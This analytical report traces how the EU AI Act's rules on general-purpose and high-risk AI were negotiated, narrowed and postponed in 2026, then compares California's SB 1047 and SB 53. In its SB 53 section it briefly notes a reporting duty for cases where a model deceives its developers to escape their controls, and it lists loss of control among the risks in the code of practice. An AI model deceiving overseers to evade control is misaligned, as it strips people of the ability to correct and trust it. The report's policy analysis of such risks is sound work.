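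The governments proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document on what a model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. Companies would follow a code of conduct, and a governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU might introduce penalties later, but only after an observation period, repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment. The governments also rejected a tiered system, so the most capable models would have had no extra duties.

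### The counter-letters and the December trilogue

Opponents of the paper also made an economic argument. Researchers, think tanks and civil-society groups published a letter backing the Spanish approach, arguing that duties on model developers would protect Europe's smaller firms. This reasoning is sound because a small company that builds a medical or recruitment tool on someone else's model must meet the high-risk requirements itself, yet cannot test or correct the model as its developer can. Europe had many more companies in this position than developers like Mistral. Bertuzzi (2024), a Euractiv journalist, reported that Parliament's negotiators made the same point when they refused to exempt the most powerful AI while leaving the burden on smaller companies. In a joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), industry associations complained of unclear definitions.

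The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept tiers but relied on codes of practice for the most capable models. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes. Parliament was open to a code but also wanted binding duties, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Under its proposal, every developer would have to give technical information to the companies using its model. Models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, would also face binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact.

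One day later the presidency sent ambassadors a new draft, which the Council of the European Union described as containing "only very limited obligations", but it went further than the three governments had asked. All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that posed systemic risks would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The draft presumed that a model posed systemic risks if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) or if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

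The trilogue began on 6 December. After 22 hours, early on 7 December, negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models (IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* describes the night). They spent most of the remaining time on police use of AI and announced a full agreement late on 8 December. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner and one of the agreement's main promoters, presented it as a balance between innovation and rights (Deutsch, 2023).

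France still tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough governments to reopen the text. Its ministries disagreed, because the culture ministry wanted to protect rights holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police. Germany decided to support the text at the end of January 2024, and Italy, which held the G7 presidency, preferred to avoid a dispute. On 2 February the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. France attached conditions, including a review of the threshold for systemic risk.

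### What the final text kept

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its rules for general-purpose models fall between Parliament's position and the three governments' paper, though on some points they are closer to one than the other.

The governments lost the main argument, since the law makes the duties binding. All developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties are close to what Parliament's negotiators were demanding on 27 November, apart from the environmental standards.

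Parliament lost a good deal of what it had sought in June 2023. The duties to reduce risks, check datasets for bias and run a quality system no longer apply to ordinary models. The binding articles also leave out the independent experts, whom Microsoft had wanted removed. Some of these changes came with the tiered plan in October, before the three governments intervened. The rest came later, while the presidency was trying to satisfy those governments.

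Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the presidency's draft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system that met this threshold when negotiators finished. At 10^26, the stricter rules would probably have covered no model on the market. The final text became stricter on this point after the three governments' paper, the opposite of what we would expect if the competitiveness argument had prevailed. Still, 10^25 was well above the computation used to train any model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released in 2023, so the stricter rules did not apply to either company at first.

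The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for example because of its reach, and can change the computing threshold as technology develops. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it estimated that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros and said that only "a handful of companies" made them.

Parliament's Article 28b had applied in full to open-source models. On 28 November 2023, the Council presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption. The final law frees open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, but still requires a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The exemption directly benefited Mistral, which had published its first model under an open licence in September 2023. However, universities and other developers of free software had also asked for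 relief, and no negotiator cited Mistral as a reason for the clause.

Parliament had proposed fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the model rules, while the three governments wanted no sanctions at the start. The final maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, a year after the duties began. This gave the governments something like the observation period they had sought, but with a fixed end.

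The three governments had wanted a code of practice in place of legal duties, but the Act made the code only one way of meeting those duties. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. However, the details of the duties moved out of the law and into the code, which gave companies another chance to influence them.

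Competitiveness is the best-supported explanation for the weakening of the rules between October and late November 2023, because the people who held up the law put their reasons in writing at the time, which is rare. Arguments about workability also contributed, since there were no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023. The three governments could not weaken the rules further because Parliament was united on this point, ChatGPT was prominent, and the other governments and the Commission were content with tiered rules.

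Both start-ups later accepted the final Act. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called it "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said the late changes had improved it significantly. Their successful lobbying may partly explain this, but the Act kept the binding duties they had warned against, which suggests that they had overstated the danger of having any rules for models.

### The filter for high-risk systems

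The change that affects the most companies concerns high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal classed any system intended for a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, as high-risk. In 2022 EU governments added an exemption for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, to leave out those unlikely to cause serious harm.

In 2023 Parliament accepted that some listed systems need not be treated as high-risk, but it wanted providers who thought their system harmless to notify the national authority, which could object within three months. The trilogue dropped the notification. The final Article 6 lets the provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk if the system only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already done, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares an assessment. The provider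 must record its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can overrule the decision later. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Parliament's legal office gave a damning opinion on the filter while negotiators were still working on it, according to a Euractiv report that nicfab reposted on a privacy forum in *AI Act*. A company that assesses its own system saves money by finding that it is not high-risk, and an authority may not check until someone complains. In favour of self-assessment, a list of uses inevitably catches trivial software, such as a program that sorts job applications by date, and authorities could not have answered every notification in three months.

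Corporate Europe Observatory called the filter a victory for big tech companies. Businesses wanted it, but governments justified it on grounds of proportionality, which would apply equally in a purely domestic market. The influence of competitiveness on this clause is unproven. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### Writing the code of practice

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of the code, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

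The drafts grew lighter in several places:

- The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 this had moved to a list of risks that companies need only consider. The final code requires them to analyse four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- An early draft promised rights holders a single point of contact through which they could complain "directly and rapidly". The March version only required companies to name a contact, and let them refuse complaints that were clearly unfounded or excessive.

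Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, protested to the Commission that a code could not narrow the risks that lawmakers had agreed on. The American government wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* criticised the AI Office for giving model developers separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants had much less access. This arrangement makes company influence likely, but it also has an ordinary explanation, since only the developers could say how they test their models. Competitiveness was a policy concern by 2025, when the Commission had begun its simplification programme, but the chairs presented their cuts as a matter of clarity and proportion.

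The code is stricter than the law on independent testing. Companies must have qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Microsoft's request to remove the experts from the Act succeeded in 2023, but the code partly restored their role in 2025.

According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on 18 July 2025 the Commission adopted guidelines on which models the rules cover, two weeks before the duties began on 2 August. About two dozen companies signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and harm its competitiveness.

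Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts, including the copyright rules, harmful to innovation. Chinese developers did not sign any of it.

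The refusals did the EU limited harm, since Meta and xAI are still bound by the Act and must prove their compliance in some other way. For most companies, this made signing the easier choice, whatever they thought of the rules. The objections centred on copyright and legal scope, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which has the most demanding content.

### The clauses compared

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so every model duty in the table is stricter than the proposal. The outcomes below are measured from Parliament's June 2023 position, except for the high-risk filter, which is measured from the 2021 proposal.

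| Clause | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Law of 2024 and outcome | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Seven, including risk reduction and checks on data | A model card and a code of conduct | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary. Narrowed | Tiered plan of October; competitiveness argument and workability |
| Duties to test models and reduce risks | All foundation models | None in law | Only models with systemic risk. Narrowed | Competitiveness argument, limited by Parliament's resistance |
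| Threshold for the stricter duties | None | No tiers | 10^25 operations or a Commission decision. Narrowed | Compromise; stricter than the 10^26 in the presidency's draft |
| Independent experts | Take part in evaluation | Not mentioned | Absent from the articles, required with exceptions in the code. Moved to a code | Shortage of testers; US companies' influence plausible |
| Open-source models | Covered in full | Not mentioned | Free of documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Narrowed | Competitiveness argument unproven |
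| Summary of training data | Copyrighted data, for generative models | Not mentioned | All training content, for all models. Strengthened | Protection of rights holders |
| Fines | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3%, from August 2026. Strengthened, with a later start | Parliament's resistance |
| High-risk filter | Provider notifies the authority, which can object | Not mentioned | Provider decides, records its reasons and registers. Narrowed | Proportionality; competitiveness argument unproven |

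## The EU AI Act amended: the 2026 postponement

In the summer of 2025, while AI developers were deciding whether to sign the code of practice, other companies were trying to stop the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had yet to begin. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI that works as a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start.

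### The campaign for a pause

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They combined a workability argument, that the rules were unclear and overlapping, with a competitiveness argument about Europe's place in the global AI race.

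A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, thought a delay would not be enough, and later that month he and Christian Klein of SAP called on lawmakers to rewrite the rules. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report had prompted the EU's simplification programme, called for the high-risk stage to be paused until its drawbacks were clearer.

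By November the Commission had changed its mind, and the practical case for a delay was strong. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate to an appropriate level. European standards turn these terms into tests, and authorities presume that a company following the standards complies. The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. Some governments were also late in appointing supervisory authorities and the bodies that check certain systems. The Commission warned that these delays could raise companies' costs significantly and slow innovation.

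Company experts do much of the work on standards committees, so some firms that wanted more time had their own experts on the late committees. That alone doesn't show that anyone deliberately delayed the work, because consensus-based committees are often slow.

### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission made its proposal on 19 November 2025 without an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, because the Commission could have compared the delay of up to 16 months with a shorter one, or with one limited to requirements that still lacked a standard. It did consult, receiving 513 replies to a call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small firms. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Even if companies saved the higher amount every year, that would be about 3% of the €14 billion a year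 that the Commission expects from all its simplification packages.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs on 18 March (European Parliament briefing, 2026). The full Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about Annex I, the list of product laws that the AI Act works alongside (Mondaq, *Digital omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council announced the governments' final approval on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*,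 2026).

In 2023, a missed deadline would have left the EU with no AI law, which France could accept. In 2026, by contrast, a missed deadline would have meant that the high-risk duties started on 2 August without standards, which the Commission, most governments and industry wanted to avoid. Members of Parliament who wanted something in return for the delay therefore had a strong bargaining position, which may help to explain why several of the Commission's cuts ended up smaller than it had proposed.

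### What lawmakers changed in the proposal

The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only after it decided that standards or other support were ready. They would have applied six months after that decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers kept those two dates as fixed starting dates and dropped the link to the Commission's decision. This gave companies certainty, but the delay no longer depends on whether that support is ready, which was the reason for it. The duties can't start sooner if the standards arrive early, and if the standards are late again, the duties will still start unless the EU postpones them a second time.

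The postponement can also exempt some systems from the duties permanently. A type of system already on sale when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same version indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

Since February 2025, the 2024 Act had also required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission proposed removing this duty and having itself and national governments encourage training instead. It argued that a single rule did not suit every firm and burdened small ones. The final law keeps a weaker duty on companies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

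The Commission's cut to registration would have had a larger effect on public scrutiny. The 2024 high-risk filter lets providers exempt their own systems without notifying an authority, so the public register was the main place where outsiders could learn of an exemption. The Commission proposed removing exempted systems from the register. Lawmakers kept them but deleted two items from each entry, including the summary of why the provider considers the system harmless. A journalist or campaigner can still see which legal conditions the company relies on, but has to ask an authority to look into the reasons.

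Smaller firms already had lighter duties. The Commission's proposal extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees. They may use simpler technical documentation, and where the law caps a fine at either a fixed sum or a share of turnover, the lower figure applies to them. Lawmakers accepted this, except that a mid-cap that breaks one of the Act's outright bans still faces the higher figure.

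Lawmakers went further than the Commission had asked on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal and the final law both made the office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission had planned to define the office's powers in a later act, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. The office can enter business premises, seal records, order companies to give access to their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise some fields, including critical infrastructure, policing and finance. The Commission estimated that its version would require 53 staff, 15 of them from other posts, while the final law only calls for adequate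 resources.

### Machinery out, medical devices in

Annex I lists product laws in two sections. A manufacturer whose product falls under a law in Section A must comply with both that law and the AI Act. For products under a law in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the AI Act's requirements apply only once the Commission has written them into the product law.

The final regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission's proposal had left it in Section A, but companies such as Siemens, which makes factory automation, and ASML, which builds the machines that print computer chips, had called for the change. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the machinery law through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that Parliament or the Council can block. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements start for other products.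 Formally, the move removes no protection, but the content of the requirements depends on delegated acts that have not yet been written, and manufacturers will have another chance to influence them.

In its medical device proposal of December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices and diagnostic tests to Section B. Lawmakers left both in Section A, so a company that sells software for reading X-rays must still prepare to comply with two laws. The device proposal is still under negotiation and could change this.

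In the preamble, lawmakers justified the machinery exemption by possible overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery law and by the "specific nature" of the sector. Overlap can't explain why they treated machinery and medical devices differently. The device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and, for most software, a notified body's approval, so it overlaps with the AI Act at least as much as the machinery law does. Lawmakers also wrote, a few paragraphs earlier, that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". Pressure from large European manufacturers explains the exemption better, and device makers were probably easier to leave out because they could pursue the same request in a separate bill. But lawmakers gave neither reason and did not mention foreign rivals in connection with machinery, so it is plausible but unproven that the competitiveness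 argument influenced the exemption.

The industries that stayed in Section A got a smaller concession. By August 2027 the Commission must identify requirements of the AI Act that a product law already covers to the same standard, and it may then limit those requirements for the products concerned. In the Council's four-column negotiating table of 8 May 2026, the paragraph explaining this power appears in the agreed text but in none of the three institutions' opening positions, which suggests that negotiators devised it to settle the dispute over Annex I. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only assists a user or improves a product's performance counts only if its failure would endanger someone.

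### What became stricter

The largest addition is a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The Commission's proposal contained nothing on this. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs, and the scandal was still recent when Parliament and the Council were preparing their amendments. Vaid Dhulia (2026), in *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules*, reported the ban before the simplification, which was the bill's official purpose.

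A company may not sell a system built for this purpose, or a general image generator without reasonable safeguards against such output if the output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Cartoons, consensual images and medical uses remain legal. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

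Competitiveness arguments against the ban were weak because no European industry depended on such software, the victims were easy to picture, and the cost of safeguards fell mainly on a few large companies, most of them foreign. The same conditions had helped to raise the GDPR's fines after the Snowden disclosures. The omnibus also offered a quick way to amend the AI Act, although lawmakers had to stretch its purpose to include the ban, partly by describing the ban as a way to clarify companies' obligations.

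Lawmakers tightened three less visible clauses as well:

- Companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The Commission had proposed February 2027.
- Companies may use sensitive personal data to detect bias only where this is "strictly necessary". The Commission had dropped the first word.
- If another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, describe known faults and give access for testing, and can now be fined for refusing. It can escape the duty by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not convert the system.

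### The rules left alone

The regulation leaves the duties for general-purpose models almost unchanged. It keeps the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, the documentation and copyright duties, and the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The Commission's power to fine model developers began in August 2026 as planned. The only change is that the Commission can no longer make a code of practice binding across the EU.

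The bans in force since February 2025 remain, as does the list of high-risk uses. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still faced this duty, though they were pleased to have more time for their high-risk systems.

### Missing standards or competitiveness?

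In the law, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards, guidance and national authorities. The preamble mentions competitiveness once, in a paragraph about standards for companies that have to comply with two laws. However, the European Commission's press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) placed the omnibus in an agenda to boost Europe's competitiveness, and in the Council of the EU's press release *AI*, the governments' negotiators welcomed lower recurring costs for companies. The Commission had begun its proposal with competitiveness, then justified the new dates by the missing standards.

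Critics on both sides disputed the official account. Some told Reuters that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that the EU had only gained time.

The complaint about Big Tech doesn't fit the details well. The amendment did not postpone the model rules, which matter most to the largest American developers, and it gave the AI Office powers over those companies' products. The main beneficiaries were manufacturers, banks and sellers of business software, many of them European. Raposo is right that the requirements for high-risk systems are largely intact, but the delay matters for products that will reach the market before December 2027 and stay exempt.

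The treatment of the model rules is also the best evidence that missing standards caused the postponement. The companies that wrote in July 2025 wanted a pause for both sets of rules, and warnings about foreign rivals had always been strongest for models. Yet lawmakers delayed only the duties that companies had no agreed way to meet, while model developers had their code of practice. The comparison is imperfect because the model duties had already taken effect and were harder to withdraw. But the EU had also extended the medical device deadlines in 2023 because of a shortage of certifiers, before simplification became its declared programme.

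Missing standards explain much less of the other changes. Companies did not need technical standards to train staff or fill in a register, and the relief for mid-caps would have been just as useful with every standard in place. These cuts came from the Commission's programme to reduce companies' costs, which it had launched in the name of competitiveness. The programme probably also made the delay easier to obtain, since a bill to reopen digital laws was already in preparation when the standards failed to arrive.

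### The clauses compared

| Clause | AI Act of 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 and outcome | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027. Postponed | Missing standards and authorities |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or other support are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028. Postponed | Missing standards and authorities |
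| AI literacy | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Commission and governments encourage it | Companies support it, with no set level. Narrowed | Cost to small firms |
| Registering systems that a provider considers harmless | Required, with a summary of reasons | Not required | Required, without the summary. Narrowed | Cost, limited by lawmakers' wish for public accountability |
| Relief for small mid-caps | None | Simpler documents; lower maximum for all fines | Same, except for fines on banned practices. Narrowed | Competitiveness argument, through the simplification programme |
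| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Shared supervision of some systems | Sole supervisor of more systems; powers to follow | Sole supervisor, with powers in the law. Strengthened | Wish for consistent supervision |
| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Requirements move to the machinery law by August 2028. Narrowed | Industry pressure; competitiveness argument unproven |
| Medical devices | AI Act applies directly | No change here; move to Section B in the December 2025 proposal | AI Act still applies directly. Unchanged so far | No recorded reason; separate bill pending |
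| Non-consensual sexual images | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026. Strengthened | Salience; no European industry to defend |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025 | No change to the duties | No change to the duties. Unchanged | Code of practice already available |

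## State frontier AI laws: California and New York

California's legislators were writing rules for the leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state, whereas the European start-ups that fought the AI Act's model rules were trying to catch up with American companies. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after legislators had agreed to weaken it.

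### SB 1047 as introduced

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well. That threshold was ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The bill set no minimum cost, so it would have reached smaller companies as computing became cheaper.

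Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon or with a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. If it could exclude that possibility, it had to certify this to the state under penalty of perjury. Otherwise it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety plan, and hold off training while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. A similar restriction applied to releasing the model.

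A new Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards, accredited outside certifiers and charged developers fees. The bill relied on self-assessment, so the division would not have approved models in advance. But a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, even if no one had been harmed.

Judging a model's dangers before training it was the hardest part to carry out. Developers can test a model only once it exists, so they would have had to infer its dangers from weaker models.

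### What changed before the vote

By June the bill no longer included the ban on training and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited this cost threshold when it called the requirements "not onerous".

The larger changes came on 15 August, in the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, had written to the committee's chair offering its support if lawmakers amended the bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists four of its requests. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), largely met three of them:

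- Abolish the Frontier Model Division. Lawmakers did so, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
- Fine developers only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Lawmakers agreed, though the Attorney General could still ask a court for an order earlier.
- Remove the reference to perjury. Lawmakers agreed.
- Drop the duty on cloud companies to check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. Lawmakers kept it.

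The committee also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties as a developer. Developers still had to be able to shut a model down, but the final text limited this to copies under their control. It also no longer listed shutdown or deletion among the orders a court could make.

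Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained most of these changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presented the package as a response to people who wanted to protect California's competitive AI industry, but he justified particular clauses mostly by their workability. He argued, for example, that developers cannot foresee every harm and cannot always specify their tests before training. Anthropic had similarly argued that the science was too young for rigid rules. Workability is therefore the best-supported cause of the August changes, although a sponsor trying to win votes had reason to make them sound like sensible repairs.

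Some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. Independent audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

### Would companies leave California?

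The same day, OpenAI (2024) asked Wiener to drop the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He wanted Congress to regulate frontier models so that companies would face one set of rules and the United States would keep its lead over China. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. *Open Letter*, a public appeal for a veto, predicted that the bill would discourage investment and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify.

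The most detailed criticism came from Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her example was Meta, which had just withheld an advanced model from Europe. This supports only the warning about releases, since Meta did not move a laboratory.

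Most of her letter was about whether the bill was workable. The bill required developers to follow guidance and run tests that did not yet exist. She also expected companies to stop releasing open-source models if they could be held liable for how others used them, which would hurt the small firms that build on those models.

After the August amendments, Lofgren wrote again, this time with Anna Eshoo, another Californian Democrat in the House. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new public reports but still opposed the bill. They pointed out that a developer in another state could release an open-source model that Californians would download. This is a better argument than the one about engineers leaving, because state borders do not stop software. However, few developers able to spend $100 million on a single model could do without business in California.

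The bill's supporters mainly replied that developers could not avoid it by leaving the state. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, wrote that it applied to every developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. They added that large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures, and rejected some investors' view that the risks were "science fiction scenarios". Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, called the feared exodus "contrived" and recalled that OpenAI had made the same threat over the EU AI Act without carrying it out.

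The two sides also disagreed about how SB 1047 compared with the EU's AI Act. An industry coalition complained in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that some of the bill's mandates went further than the Act's, while Bengio and his co-authors called the bill less restrictive. Both had a point. SB 1047 required yearly independent audits and a shutdown capability, which the AI Act does not require of model developers, but the AI Act covers far more companies and has a lower computing threshold.

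### Newsom's veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not accept OpenAI's case for leaving frontier AI regulation to Washington. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for the state, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

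Much less of the message is about competitiveness. Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail innovation. He did not predict that companies would leave or that another state or country would gain, so the warning alone was not a competitiveness argument. But less than two weeks earlier, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he had said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI and was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

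The objection to the threshold is reasonable, since a small model trained on dangerous biological data could be riskier than a huge general one. Google had told the EU much the same in 2023. But the logical remedy would be to cover more developers, including the small firms that the $100 million floor exempted, and the companies asking for a veto did not want that. Newsom did not propose another measure of risk either.

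Judging by his remarks at the conference, concerns about competitiveness probably contributed to the veto, though his official reasons were mainly about measuring risk. The law he signed a year later is good evidence of how much the threshold mattered to him.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and the former state Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check those disclosures. They considered computing power a useful first filter, best combined with other measures.

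Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began that year with little more than whistleblower protection and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster also proposed in SB 1047. After the report appeared, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Lawmakers cite the report in the law's opening findings, which shows that it influenced them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the computing-power threshold that Newsom had criticised. A frontier model is still one trained with more than 10^26 operations, now including any later fine-tuning. The fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and revenue indicates even less about a model's dangers than computing power does. Newsom's objection to the threshold therefore can't have been decisive on its own. In his defence, covering the wrong models does less damage when the duties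 are light, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, fines can reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

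The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, by which time the warning may be too late to help.

In other respects, SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 did. Large developers must send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They must also report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

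These duties from SB 1047 did not return:

- not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe;
- to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, with damages for violations;
- to be able to shut a model down;
- to hire an independent auditor every year;
- to send the Attorney General a signed yearly statement of compliance;
- for cloud companies, to check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

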